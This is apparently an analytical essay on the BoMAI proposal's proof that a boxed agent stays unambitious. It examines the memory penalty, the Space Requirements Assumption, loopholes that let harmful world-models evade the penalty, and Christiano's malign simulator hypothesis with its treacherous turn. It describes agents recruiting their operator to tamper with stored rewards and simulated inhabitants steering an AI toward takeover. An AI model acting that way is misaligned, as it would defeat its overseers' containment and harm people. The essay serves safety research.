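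Cohen and colleagues therefore call BoMAI "probably asymptotically unambitious". It needs the word "probably" because a fixed β leaves some chance that step 2 fails, and "asymptotically" because the theorem puts no limit on i₀, so BoMAI could plan with harmful models any finite number of times before then.

Cohen discussed this early period in the 2019 debate on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, when the prior penalized time rather than memory. He described i₀ as the later of two dates, the date by which the prior had ruled out models like the stored-reward model and the date by which the leading model had become accurate. He considered having the mentor choose every action until both dates had passed. This would cover the wait for the prior, but the extra mentor episodes would also delay the second date. Once the prior had ruled out those models, BoMAI could be dangerous only if it was confused,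 which Cohen compared to a self-driving car. He couldn't think of a plausible model that would be dangerous during this period, but he gave that little weight because it had taken him months to notice the stored-reward model.

The memory version does better here, since with a small enough β heavy models will probably never lead, which leaves only the wait for accuracy. "Confused" is a misleading word for what can go wrong during that wait, because a model that has been right about everything so far but will go wrong next year is already inaccurate by the theorem's standard.

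### Does the proof need the penalty?

Paul Christiano objected that trial and error would be enough. A model loses weight each time it is wrong about an action BoMAI takes, so a result about the limit would hold without the penalty. Cohen wanted a guarantee that did not rely on dangerous trials, but Christiano thought Cohen's proof still dealt with other troublesome models only through the same unsatisfying fact that anything that happens finitely often disappears in the limit. Cohen disagreed, saying that every part of his proof served to make predictions about untried actions approach their benign values "without ever being tested".

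In the memory version, each of them is right about part of the proof. Step 1 is trial and error, as Christiano said. If a harmful light model makes its first mistake in episode 5,000, the theorem allows BoMAI to make the same mistake, and that could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Steps 2 and 3 deal with models that make no mistakes on-policy, so trial and error cannot remove them. Under Christiano's argument, the stored-reward model could lead for a million episodes in which tampering looked impossible, and BoMAI would then try tampering when an opportunity came up. If the stored-reward model is heavy, the betting argument shows that the penalty will probably keep it from ever leading, in which case BoMAI will not make even one attempt because of it. This reply is stronger than the theorem's because it does not depend on the limit, but it does require that the stored-reward model need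 more memory and that β be small enough.

### How small is small enough?

Cohen and colleagues do not give a value for β, but their proof yields one if the rest of the prior is specified. The figures below are arithmetic based on the proof and do not appear in the paper. Suppose that the prior is a product,

w(ν) = w_k (1 − β) β^ℓ,

where the weights w_k of the different machines add up to 1 and ℓ can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − β makes the weights of the different tape lengths add up to 1 as well. If μ runs on machine k with ℓ_μ cells, then

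w(μ) = w_k (1 − β) β^(ℓ_μ)

W = (1 − β) · (β^(ℓ_μ+1) + β^(ℓ_μ+2) + …) = β^(ℓ_μ+1)

chance of failure ≤ W / w(μ) = β / ((1 − β) w_k).

The number of cells that μ uses cancels out, so this bound is the same whether tracking the room takes a thousand cells or a trillion. The bound does depend on w_k, the weight of μ's machine. If each bit of description halves the weight, a machine that takes 1,000 bits to describe has w_k = 2^−1000. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, β must then be about 2^−1007, since 100 is a little less than 2^7, which means that one extra cell of memory reduces a model's weight as much as 1,007 extra bits of description would.

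| Description of μ's machine | Accepted chance of failure | β needed (approximate) | Cost of one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1% | 2^−107 | 107 bits |
| 1,000 bits | 1% | 2^−1007 | 1,007 bits |
| 1,000 bits | 1 in a million | 2^−1020 | 1,020 bits |
| 1,000,000 bits | 1% | 2^−1,000,007 | 1,000,007 bits |

Lowering the chance of failure requires only a slightly harsher penalty per cell. Nearly all of the harshness is due to the length of μ's description, because the penalty for one cell has to outweigh the penalty for μ's whole program. The proof requires this because it covers the worst case, a heavy model that has almost no program and needs just one cell more than μ. A real harmful model would also have to describe the world to predict well, so its program could not be anything like 1,000 bits shorter than μ's. A milder β might therefore be enough, but the proof does not show how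 much milder.

The bound also depends on how complex the true world-model μ is, which nobody knows. μ must predict every episode, including what the operator brings into the room. That depends on the world outside, so μ's program has to model the world as a whole. Somebody has to choose β before the first episode. If they choose 2^−1007 and μ's machine turns out to need 1,100 bits, the bound on the chance of failure is about 2^93, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. A small enough β exists for each possible world, but no single value works for all of them. Choosing a small β also has a drawback, because BoMAI then takes longer to adopt accurate models that need a lot of memory.

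A stronger assumption would relax the bound a great deal. The Space Requirements Assumption guarantees only that harmful models use more memory than μ, which could mean a single cell. If they all needed at least d extra cells, the same calculation would give

chance of failure ≤ β^d / ((1 − β) w_k).

With a 1,000-bit machine, a 1% chance of failure and d equal to a million, β could be as high as about 0.9993. So the amount of extra memory harmful models need matters almost as much as whether they need any.

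These figures apply to the 2020 prior. Under the definition of space that Cohen and colleagues adopted in 2021, the space two models use can differ by a fraction of a cell. A machine with 1,001 states uses about 0.0014 cells more than a machine with 1,000 states and the same tape, so β penalizes them almost equally. Lemma 4 still holds in the limit, but the proof needs a far smaller β. If harmful models use at least one cell more than μ, the bound is nearly the same as before, with an extra factor of about 1.64.

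### Do endlessly many models get endless chances?

In 2019, when β set the time penalty, Wei Dai had two worries about it. The benign world-model might be extremely complex, so a harmful one could perhaps have a short enough description to make up for being slow. Harmful models would also get "more chances to 'win'" as BoMAI went through more world-models over its lifetime.

Cohen told Dai to look at the order of the quantifiers in the proofs, where one β works against all the rival models. If the proofs had instead given a separate β for each rival, Dai's worry would have been justified, because the infinitely many rivals might need smaller and smaller values of β, with no value above zero small enough for them all.

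The reply holds for the memory version because new rivals do not add to the heavy models' total weight W. The bound on the chance that any heavy model ever leads depends on W, so it is the same for a million heavy models that share this weight as for one that has all of it.

But this does not answer Dai's point about complexity. The proof fixes the true world before choosing β, and a more complex world requires a smaller β. Lemma 1 also does not protect against harmful light models that have not yet made a mistake.

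### Two ways for a harmful model to survive

The contest between one harmful model and one benign model is simpler. Write β as 2^−b, so that each cell costs b bits, and again let each bit of description halve the weight. Suppose that the benign model ν takes K bits to describe and uses ℓ cells, that the harmful model ν′ takes K′ bits and uses ℓ′ cells, and that both give the same probability to everything that has happened. The evidence then cancels out, and

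log₂ [ w(ν′ | h) / w(ν | h) ] = (K − K′) − b (ℓ′ − ℓ).

The harmful model's lead, in bits, is the description it saves minus b times its extra cells. A lead of 20 bits means that it has about a million times as much weight. Some made-up cases:

| Description bits saved by the harmful model | Extra cells it needs | Its lead if b = 10 | Its lead if b = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | +20 | −20 |
| 40 | 0 | +40 | +40 |
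| 40 | −1 (one fewer) | +50 | +70 |

A harmful model that needs extra cells can lead only if β penalizes those cells too weakly. In the first row, the benign model leads for any b above 20.

If a harmful model needs the same number of memory cells as the benign model, both get the same memory penalty, so the harmful model leads at every β if its program is shorter. If it needs fewer cells, lowering β increases its lead. When the benign model is μ, such a harmful model is a counterexample to the Space Requirements Assumption if it is sufficiently accurate, and lowering β will never remove it.

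## What supports the claim that modelling the outside world takes more memory?

The safety theorem assumes that every harmful, accurate world-model uses more memory than μ, the perfectly accurate one. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with an intuition and a small survey of neural networks. They also hope it might follow from some other reasonable assumption.

### Why the outside world should need extra cells

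Any accurate model has to keep track of the room, because what the operator types depends on what he has just read, what he remembers and what he is thinking. The stored-reward model would mispredict the rewards if it left this out. It also has to predict what will happen outside the room, which should take additional memory.

Suppose that the room can be in 8 states that matter for prediction and the outside world in 4. Recording the state of the room takes 3 binary cells, because 2³ = 8. If every state of the room can occur together with every state of the outside world, there are 32 combinations, and recording which one holds takes 5 cells. In general, with R states of the room and O states of the outside world,

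log₂(R × O) = log₂ R + log₂ O.

The second term could be very large. The room contains one person and a screen, while the outside world contains everyone he might talk to and every machine they might use.

The stored-reward model has few ways to avoid using this extra memory. It can't keep the state of the outside world on the unbounded tape, because the head on that tape does not move during an episode. It can't finish its forecast before the episode starts, because what the operator does later depends on answers that BoMAI has not yet given, and a table covering every possible answer would be far too big. It also can't erase its record of the room to make space. If an episode has ten actions, the model must forecast what happens to the third reward before BoMAI takes the fourth action, and then resume simulating the room to predict what the operator types next.

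The sum depends on the outside world being able to vary independently of the room. If the operator always did the same thing after leaving, O would be 1, and the outside world would add log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The more of the outside world a model can infer from the state of the room, the less it has to store separately.

A model that predicts the room and the outside world also predicts the room, so it needs at least as much memory as the most memory-efficient model that predicts the room equally well. But the theorem requires it to use more. Even the weaker claim holds only if both models have to be accurate for the same actions, and μ has to be accurate for all actions, while a harmful model has to be accurate only for those that BoMAI takes.

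### What the accuracy condition rules out

The intuition fails for coarse models. In the example above, a model that lumped the room's states into two groups and the outside world's states into another two would need only 2 cells, one fewer than an exact model of the room alone. The assumption's strict standard of accuracy excludes such models in the limit.

With the coin that a model puts at 0.501 instead of 0.5, for example, the errors add up as follows:

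| Tosses | Total variation distance between model and truth |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.998 |

For independent tosses like these, a model that never stops making errors meets the accuracy condition only if the errors shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. In the limit, therefore, a harmful model can't save memory by permanently modelling the room imprecisely.

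However, the limit can be a long way off. The model that puts the coin at 0.501 loses on average only about 0.000003 bits of its lead per toss. If the penalty for each cell is 1,007 bits, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-bit machine, a model that saves one cell by making this error would keep the resulting lead over μ for about 350 million tosses. During that time, the competition is mainly among inexact models, which the assumption doesn't cover. A rough model of the room may also tend to need less memory than an equally rough model of the room and the outside world. That seems plausible to me, but it is a separate claim, and an inexact model can drop some details of the room in favor of details of the outside world.

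The condition also does little to constrain the part of a harmful model that makes it harmful. The stored-reward model has to be right about the room and about what the operator brings back to it, but BoMAI may never test the model's account of how tampering would work, so that account can be crude. The model might then need much less extra memory than the size of the outside world would lead one to expect.

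### A survey of ten neural networks

Cohen and colleagues tested the more general claim that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for learning agents, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a spacecraft. In September 2019, they consulted a public leaderboard where users had posted their agents.

For each task, they looked at agents that scored above the median and used a neural network, and picked the one with the smallest memory. Picking the smallest makes sense because the assumption is about how little memory a model can get by with. They took the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and the number of variables in the task's state as a stand-in for the size of the environment. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, where the second measure breaks down. Some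 other tasks had no agent that qualified. Ten remained:

| Task | State variables | Widest hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks tend to go with wider networks. The rank correlation is about 0.90, where 1 would mean that both columns put the tasks in exactly the same order.

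The figure of 11 for Walker2d and Ant looks too low. The two-legged Walker2d has six joints and the four-legged Ant has eight. Each joint has an angle and a speed, which makes 12 and 16 variables before counting the body. This barely affects the overall pattern. Even if Ant were the largest of the ten environments and Walker2d came just below the two BipedalWalker tasks, the correlation would still be about 0.85.

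The bigger problem is that these networks are policies rather than world-models. They choose actions and don't have to predict anything. The Pendulum network receives the pendulum's current position and speed at every step and only has to output how hard to push. It doesn't have to store where the pendulum was, whereas a world-model has to carry the state of the room from one step to the next.

Width is also a loose measure of working memory. It counts the numbers a layer holds at once but leaves out the network's weights, the fixed numbers that connect one layer to the next. BoMAI's machine would have to keep the weights on its bounded tape or build them into its rules. Two neighboring layers of 1,600 units each would have 2.56 million weights between them.

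Something other than the size of the environment also affects network width. The two LunarLander tasks have the same spacecraft and moon and differ only in how the agent controls the engines, yet one network is twice as wide as the other. Some of the variation may come from habit, since five of the ten widths are powers of two, a common choice among programmers. A narrower network might have done just as well if anyone had tried it.

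A proper test of the assumption would compare two environments, one of which contains everything in the other and more. Cohen and colleagues name this as the next step and report that they had not found existing data for it. The two BipedalWalker tasks come closest, since the Hardcore version uses the same walker but adds obstacles. The Hardcore network is four times as wide, which fits the assumption, although the state has 24 variables in both tasks. But this is a single pair, and different programmers trained the two networks with different algorithms.

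A proper nested test would be worth running and could produce a counterexample, but it could not establish the assumption, which covers every possible program. If a trained network fails with 100 units of memory, a better program might still succeed with the same amount. Cohen and colleagues say they present the survey mostly to show that the assumption can be studied empirically, and that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". I'd go further and treat the survey as almost no evidence either way, because the ten networks could easily show this pattern even if the assumption were false.

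### Reusing the operator's thoughts

In the 2019 discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, David Krueger objected that a harmful model could reuse its simulation of the operator's thoughts about the future. His objection challenges the idea that the outside world is something extra to model. Joe Collman had already suggested that, conversely, simulating what the operator does after he leaves could help a model understand his mind, and so predict the rewards he gives during the episode.

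Krueger added that practical models trade accuracy for simplicity, which might make modelling the outside world more attractive than modelling the operator's idea of it. Cohen expected the reuse to be imperfect, but conceded that a clever harmful model could gain from it if the operator's picture of the future was about as accurate as the world-model.

That exchange was about a penalty on time, where reuse saves steps, but reuse also saves storage under a penalty on memory. Suppose the operator decides during the episode to phone a technician once he gets out. This plan is part of his brain state, so μ has to store it too, and the harmful stored-reward model can use the same record. If forecasting the outside world takes 2 cells and the plan already supplies one of them, the stored-reward model needs only 1 extra cell. With β at 1/4, the entered-reward model's advantage from the memory penalty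 falls from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4.

Cohen's reply is weaker for memory than it was for time. Computing any event that the operator fails to imagine takes extra steps but not necessarily extra cells, because the tape only has to be long enough for the step that uses the most cells. If modelling the room takes 3 cells at that step and 2 the rest of the time, a brief calculation about the outside world could use the third cell while it is idle, without lengthening the tape.

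Krueger's remark about practical models is more worrying, because it suggests that a model could simulate the outside world in place of part of the room. Suppose BoMAI proposes experiments and the operator scores each one by how well he expects it to turn out. A model could predict the score by simulating his brain, or it could simulate the experiment and assume that he judges it correctly, which might take far less memory. An agent that planned with the second model would have a reason to influence the outside world, since the predicted reward depends on how the experiment actually goes.

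The accuracy condition rules out this shortcut in the limit, because the operator sometimes misjudges an experiment and the shortcut can't predict when. Suppose he is wrong about one proposal in a hundred and μ predicts every mistake. The shortcut then loses about 0.08 bits of its lead over μ per proposal. At 1,007 bits per cell, it would stay ahead for about 12,500 proposals if it used one fewer cell than μ, and for about 12.5 billion if it used a million fewer.

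## Can a model of the outside world avoid the extra memory?

The argument for the Space Requirements Assumption relies on the assumptions that a machine must keep all its stored information on its tape and that a cell storing one fact can't be used for anything else in the meantime. Neither is true of Turing machines in general, so a harmful world-model might need no more bounded tape than μ, the perfectly accurate world-model.

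### Moving memory into the machine's states

The penalty β^ℓ, as Cohen and colleagues defined it in 2020, applies only to tape, so a machine with enough states can avoid it by storing information in its current state instead.

Suppose a world-model is a machine whose bounded tape has 2 cells. The tape can hold 00, 01, 10 or 11, and the head can be on the left or the right cell, which makes 4 × 2 = 8 arrangements. A second machine can do without this tape by having eight states for every state of the first, one for each arrangement. For example, if the first machine is in state q and reads a 0, it might write a 1, move right and go into state p. The second machine gets the same effect by going from state (q, 00, left) to state (p, 10, right), and from (q, 01, left) to (p, 11, right). It treats the other four tapes as the first machine does, so it gives each series of observations and rewards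 the same probability as the first machine does.

In general, ℓ cells have 2^ℓ possible contents and ℓ head positions, so a machine with S states becomes one with S·ℓ·2^ℓ states. With 1,000 states and 40 cells, that is about 4 × 10^16 states. The number is far larger for any realistic room but still finite, and the 2020 list of world-models includes every finite machine.

Any harmful, accurate model that runs on a finite length of tape therefore has a twin with ℓ = 0. The stored-reward model should be one such model, since its account of tampering can be crude. The twin uses no bounded tape, so it cannot use more than μ does. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but this assumption is false as the 2020 paper states it.

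How much this matters depends on how the prior weights the machines themselves, which the 2020 paper leaves open. One option is to weight each machine by the length of the shortest program that outputs its rules, as the spring 2019 version did. Such a program can write out the original machine's rules and then apply the construction above. If the instructions for the construction take 500 bits and the tape has a trillion cells, the program grows by about 540 bits, since 40 bits are enough to write the number of cells. At 1,007 bits per cell, the construction avoids a penalty of about 10^15 bits.

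The entered-reward model can avoid its penalty in the same way. Program length alone then decides between the two models at every β, so the memory penalty makes no difference. This is a worse problem than Christiano's lookup tables, which would eventually lose their lead, because a machine that has moved its tape into its states predicts just as well in every later episode.

A penalty on each state has a very different effect. Suppose that the penalty is one bit per state, that the entered-reward model's machine has 1,000 states, and that the stored-reward model needs a few more cells. If all the stored-reward model's rules can depend on the contents of those cells, the states don't need to record a head position, and moving d of the cells into the states multiplies the number of states by 2^d.

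| Extra cells | Penalty if they stay on the tape (1,007 bits each) | Penalty if they move into the states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,007 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 2 | 2,014 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 10 | 10,070 bits | 1,023,000 bits |
| 20 | 20,140 bits | about 1 billion bits |

The harmful model saves 7 bits by moving a single cell of memory from tape into its states and loses by moving more, so extra memory is penalized again. The proof still fails, because it needs the harmful models' share of the weight to vanish as β shrinks, and β has no effect on memory held in states. As long as both models keep the rest of their memory on tape, a harmful model with one extra cell never falls more than 1,000 bits behind, however small β is.

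The 2021 article by Cohen and colleagues closes this gap by measuring Space as ℓ + log₂ S, so the penalty set by β applies to states as well. A machine with 1,000 states and 2 cells then has a Space of 11.97, while its twin with 8,000 states and no tape has 12.97. Moving the whole tape into the states always adds log₂ ℓ to Space, so it never reduces the penalty, whatever the value of β.

The prior also divides by N_S, the number of machines with S states, which lowers the twin's weight further. The logarithm of N_S grows like S log S, because every rule must also name one of S next states. This is somewhat faster than the growth proportional to S given in the article, so the penalty for extra states is larger, but the entropy of the prior is still finite.

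Some memory still goes uncounted. Space does not include the position of the head on the bounded tape, which can hold as much information as 40 cells on a tape of a trillion cells. The head on the unbounded tape cannot move during an episode, but the definition doesn't stop it from rewriting the cell it rests on. This uncounted memory helps μ as much as it helps a harmful model, so it could matter only if the two models differed by a few dozen cells or less.

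Counting states also has a drawback, because a machine's states contain its program as well as any data it holds there. A harmful model that needs one more cell than μ but has half as many states uses exactly as much Space as μ, so it would be a counterexample to the 2021 assumption. The assumption is therefore partly a claim about program size, which the intuition about storing the outside world does not support.

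### Borrowing memory that is already full

Under the 2021 definition, a harmful model can still save memory by using the same cells for two purposes. Designers of memory-saving algorithms have typically assumed that memory used for storage can't be used for anything else, as Koucký, Mertz and Sami (2026) note in *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing*. Buhrman, Cleve, Koucký, Loff and Speelman dropped this assumption in 2014, when they introduced catalytic computing. A catalytic machine has a small clean workspace and a larger memory already full of arbitrary data. It may overwrite the data while it computes, but it must restore them exactly by the end.

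This is possible because the machine changes the data only in ways that it can undo. Suppose that two memory cells hold the numbers 5 and 2, which describe the room, and that the machine wants to multiply two numbers about the outside world, 3 and 4:

| Step | First borrowed cell | Second borrowed cell | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the product of the borrowed cells to the output | 5 | 2 | 10 |
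| Add 3 to the first cell, then subtract the product | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| Add 4 to the second cell, then add the product | 8 | 6 | 42 |
| Subtract 3 from the first cell, then subtract the product | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Subtract 4 from the second cell | 5 | 2 | 12 |

The output is 3 × 4, and the room's data are back in place. Every term that involves the 5 or the 2 has cancelled, so the same steps work for any initial contents. Buhrman and colleagues used programs of this kind to show that a machine with a tiny workspace and enough memory that is already full of data can solve problems that researchers widely believe it could not solve with the workspace alone.

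A harmful model could use this to save memory. Suppose the state of the room takes 3 cells and μ needs 2 blank cells as scratch space to work out how the room changes, for a total of 5. A harmful model that also keeps a 2-cell record of the outside world would need 7 cells if it stored the record separately. It could instead keep the record in the scratch cells and borrow them catalytically whenever it updates the room. It would then need 5 cells plus whatever clean workspace the borrowing takes. If it could get that workspace without using extra cells, it would tie with μ, which is enough to break the assumption.

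That is a possibility rather than a counterexample, because catalytic methods work only for some calculations, and simulating a person may not be one of them. The most efficient version of μ might also not need the scratch cells, in which case there would be nothing to share.

### What the one-way tapes prevent

The multiplication above uses the 3 twice, once to add it and once to subtract it, and does the same with the 4, so the machine has to be able to reread its input. Vinciguerra (2026), in *An Operator Approach to Register Programs for Catalytic Computing*, proved that rereading is unavoidable for programs that use their output cells only to collect results. If such a program reads its input at most twice, it can compute only straight-line functions, however many cells it borrows. It needs at least four readings to compute a polynomial of degree above three.

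BoMAI's world-models mostly lack this option because their action and noise tapes run only one way. A model can reread the current action until the head moves on, but it cannot reread past actions or coin tosses, and it cannot access the unbounded tape until the episode ends. It can borrow memory for a calculation within a step, as in the example with the scratch cells, because it can still read the state of the room. It cannot use borrowed memory to replace a record of earlier steps.

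Research on streaming, where an algorithm reads a long series of inputs in order, supports this. In *Streaming with Catalytic Memory*, Kaplan, Kaplan and Kaplan (2026) report that borrowed memory is powerful for algorithms that read their input several times but offers no advantage to those that read it once. In *Computing over Data Streams using Catalytic Space*, Becker, Chakraborty, Chanda and colleagues (2026) prove the one-pass result by counting the possible configurations of a machine's memory. The result also holds for randomized algorithms.

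A similar count works for the room. Suppose a model borrows the 3 cells that hold the room's 8 states and has 2 cells of its own. Its 5 cells have 32 configurations. For every outside state that could affect its later predictions, it needs 8 configurations, one for each room state it may have to restore. It can therefore keep track of at most four outside states, which its own 2 cells could do without any borrowing.

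This gives part of the Space Requirements Assumption stronger support. With R states of the room and O states of the outside world, a model needs at least R × O configurations, however it is programmed, if every combination can occur and affects the rewards it will predict later in the episode. But this counts only what a model has to store from one action to the next, and μ may need more cells than that for its calculations. A harmful model could use that much extra space to store its record of the outside world, and so need no more memory than μ.

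### Recomputing instead of remembering

A machine can also save memory by recomputing a result each time it needs it. Williams (2025) used this approach in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* to show that any calculation that takes a multitape Turing machine t steps can run in memory of order √(t log t). Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant had found the previous bound, of order t/log t, 50 years earlier. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is about 25 billion cells and the new one is about 6 million. BoMAI's world-models run on multitape Turing machines, the kind the theorem covers.

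The method divides a run of t steps into blocks of b steps. Computing a block requires only the results of the block just before it and of the few blocks that last changed the stretches of tape it uses. Those blocks depend on earlier ones, so the last block is at the top of a tree with about t/b levels. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores one block's result at each level, which takes (t/b) × b = t cells and so saves no memory.

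James Cook and Ian Mertz published a much better procedure in 2024, which grew out of catalytic computing. It reuses the same memory at every level and needs on the order of

b + (t/b) · log b

cells. Longer blocks increase the first term and shrink the second, and the two balance when b is about √(t log t). The machine pays for this in time, because it may recompute the same block over and over. The 2019 prior would have penalized that heavily, but a memory penalty lets a world-model recompute as much as it needs to.

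A harmful model could use this method to forecast what an operator will do after he leaves, and it wouldn't have to store all the intermediate results. But it would still need a record of the outside world. It couldn't recompute the world's entire history just from initial conditions built into its rules, because that history depends on everything BoMAI has printed and on the results of earlier coin tosses, and the machine can't reread either.

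A model of the outside world could keep its own list of BoMAI's actions on the bounded tape, but the tape's length is fixed, so the list would eventually outgrow it. A message of 100 characters from an alphabet of 27 takes about 476 bits, so an episode of ten messages takes about 4,755. A tape of a billion cells would be full after about 210,000 episodes. Recomputing from the beginning works only for things that depend on neither BoMAI's actions nor chance, such as the phases of the moon.

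These theorems also describe how memory grows as problems get larger, without specifying constant factors. The assumption compares two particular numbers of cells, and a difference of one cell can decide whether it holds, so Williams's theorem can't supply a counterexample for any given room. The theorem doesn't support the assumption either, since μ can use the same methods.

Borrowing and recomputing therefore weaken the assumption without refuting it. A harmful model may need extra cells only to store facts about the outside world, and few or none for its calculations about them. The margin between it and μ could then be much smaller than you would expect from the size of the outside world, and a smaller margin requires a harsher β. In the earlier example of a 1,000-bit machine and a 1% chance of failure, cutting the margin from a million cells to ten lowers the β needed from about 0.9993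 to about 2^−101.

### Forecasts that count as benign

The definition of "benign" can include harmful models, so the theorem may not rule them out, whether or not they save memory. In a deterministic world, the stored-reward model can meet this definition by matching a forecast of the memory cell's final contents.

The problem does not go away if the world is random. Suppose that after BoMAI's crafted answer the operator types 0.3, and that he then arranges tampering that succeeds with probability 0.7 and puts 1.0 in the cell. The stored-reward model predicts 1.0 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3. No function of the state of the world just after he types can match this, because it would have a single value. But a slightly different model could predict the average every time:

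0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

This average depends only on the state of the world at that moment, so the second model meets the definition of benign. BoMAI maximizes expected reward, so it makes the same choice with either model, because 0.79 is more than the 0.6 it would expect for an ordinary answer. If nobody tampers after ordinary answers, the second model also fits the whole record.

The definition also has trouble with the original stored-reward model, because Cohen and colleagues require a feature to have a value at some point between each action and the next. In an episode of ten actions, the cell that holds the third reward does not reach its final value until after the tenth action, so that final value is not a feature. The same is true for every action but the last. In such an episode, the stored-reward model counts as benign if it matches a forecast. If it matches nothing, it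 counts as non-benign, but for the same reason as a model that is merely strange, not for the reason that makes it dangerous.

The definition of "benign" needs restating, because BoMAI could settle on a "benign" model, as the theorem guarantees, and still try to recruit its operator. This doesn't refute the Space Requirements Assumption, which concerns only non-benign models.

One repair could be to admit only features that depend on nothing outside the room. This would still admit the number the operator types, but exclude a forecast that relies on current facts about the outside world, such as whether a technician is on duty. However, it would also admit a cruder forecast that assumes average conditions outside and uses only the operator's state of mind to estimate how likely he is to arrange tampering.

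A stricter repair would accept only models that agree with the entered reward for every possible action. That excludes all these forecasts, but it also excludes harmless models that make odd predictions about untried actions. Suppose neither BoMAI nor its mentor ever writes in Latin, and some model predicts a reward of 0 for any answer in Latin. That model doesn't have to represent the operator's knowledge of Latin, so it might need less memory than μ, which would make the assumption false.

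A good definition would have to exclude a model only if it predicts a high reward because of later events in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues treat world-models as black boxes and compare only their rewards with those in the real world, so there is no obvious way to check why a model makes a prediction.

The crude forecast from the operator's state of mind is the hardest case. Everything it uses is already part of the state of the room, so the model has nothing extra to store. Its extra calculation might fit into the scratch cells that μ needs anyway. If the definition counts this model as benign, the theorem does not rule out an agent that recruits its operator. Otherwise, the model is non-benign and may need no more tape than μ. The 2021 version of the assumption might then hold only by the fraction of a cell that the model's extra rules add to its Space.

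## Could a simulated civilization be the shortest accurate predictor?

Instead of describing the operator and the room, a world-model's program could describe another universe in which intelligent life evolves and works out what the operator will type. Such a program is a simulator hypothesis. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that it could be shorter than any direct description of the same data. The simulated inhabitants might predict accurately for years and then make a false prediction when they had something to gain. That would make the world-model malign, meaning it contains an agent that shapes the predictions to serve its own ends.

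The essay predates BoMAI. It concerns the universal prior, which penalizes only description length, and a predictor that averages over all its hypotheses.

### People instead of an address

In Christiano's example, an AI predicts the next bits from a camera, and people use its predictions to make important economic decisions. A direct model must specify the laws of physics and then identify the camera within the universe. The laws may be short, but identifying the camera's output takes a long description, because it must specify the planet, the camera's position and movement, and how the camera turns light into bits.

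A simulator hypothesis does without the address:

1. The program specifies a simple universe and runs it for a very long time. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can produce universes rich enough for life.
2. The program specifies an output channel, which is a rule for reading bits out of that universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later account of the argument, gives examples from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The channel might be one particular cell, read at a fixed frequency, or whether the number of live cells is odd or even.
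3. The inhabitants learn their own physics and find that a very short program could generate it. They list the simplest rules by which somebody might read bits out of their universe.
4. They work out who might use such bits to make decisions, and they arrange parts of their universe so that the likely channels carry accurate predictions. The model gains weight.
5. When a false prediction would be valuable to them, they make one. Christiano calls this the treacherous turn.

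Only some civilizations would try this, but even a low probability adds little to the length of the description. If one in a thousand would, it adds about 10 bits.

Step 4 relies on what Christiano calls the anthropic update. The inhabitants' predictions matter only if somebody uses a prior that favors universes like theirs, and uses it for a decision worth influencing. They can ignore all other data. If 10^24 sequences remain and they give each an equal share, the right one costs only about 80 bits. With made-up numbers for the rest:

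| What the program has to settle | Direct model | Simulator hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 50 bits | 30 bits |
| Where the camera is and how it works | 400 bits | – |
| Output channel | – | 40 bits |
| Inhabitants decide to make predictions | – | 10 bits |
| Which important sequence they predict | – | 80 bits |
| Total | 450 bits | 160 bits |

The simulator hypothesis would lead by 290 bits. Christiano thought agents like these probably make up the largest part of the universal prior, "perhaps by far", if people use it for a meaningful decision.

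BoMAI's world-models also have to read actions, so a simulator hypothesis here needs extra bits for an input channel. That channel gives the inhabitants evidence about BoMAI's world, because BoMAI's actions respond to what the operator actually typed. As Cohen noted in the 2019 discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the inhabitants can also treat their own earlier output as a largely correct record, because what they do matters only if it is.

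### False predictions that nobody tests

The safety theorem allows simulated aliens to make any finite number of false predictions about actions that BoMAI takes. But, as a commenter described in 2019, the inhabitants could also influence BoMAI without getting any tested prediction wrong. Suppose that the inhabitants want BoMAI to choose action B:

| Action | True reward | Reward the model predicts |
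|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The mentor's best action | 0.6 | 0.6 |

BoMAI chooses B and receives 0.7, as predicted. If neither BoMAI nor the mentor ever tries A, the model could remain the most probable forever. The inhabitants' main constraint is that B must earn at least as much as the mentor's best action, because the mentor's episodes test that prediction.

Cohen replied that the model is benign unless the inhabitants pick actions for their effects outside the room. If they do, the model's rewards depend on outside events, and the 2019 assumption about useless computation excludes it. In the memory version, the Space Requirements Assumption must exclude such models instead, and the definition of "benign" must not allow forecasts of outside events.

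### Shorter or faster?

The 2019 debate about simulated aliens concerned the prior that penalized time. Because that prior heavily penalized an exact simulation of quantum physics, Wei Dai worried that the leading world-model would be an alien superintelligence that predicted the operator with faster methods. He worried that it would eventually use BoMAI to manipulate the operator and take over the world.

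Cohen asked him to compare two programs. Algorithm A is whatever method the aliens use to predict the operator. Algorithm B simulates aliens who decide to run A, runs A, and at some point makes the treacherous turn. Because B has to simulate the aliens as well as run A, it is slower and should lose to A.

Dai answered that B might still be shorter. He compared the problem to programming a robot, stranded on a planet without technology, to eventually reach another star. The shortest program for this is probably a general intelligence with a reason to travel. A program that listed every invention the robot would need could be far longer. Dai added that β has to be close to 1 for BoMAI to adopt an accurate model of physics within a reasonable time. The extra steps in B would then hardly count, and program length would decide between the two.

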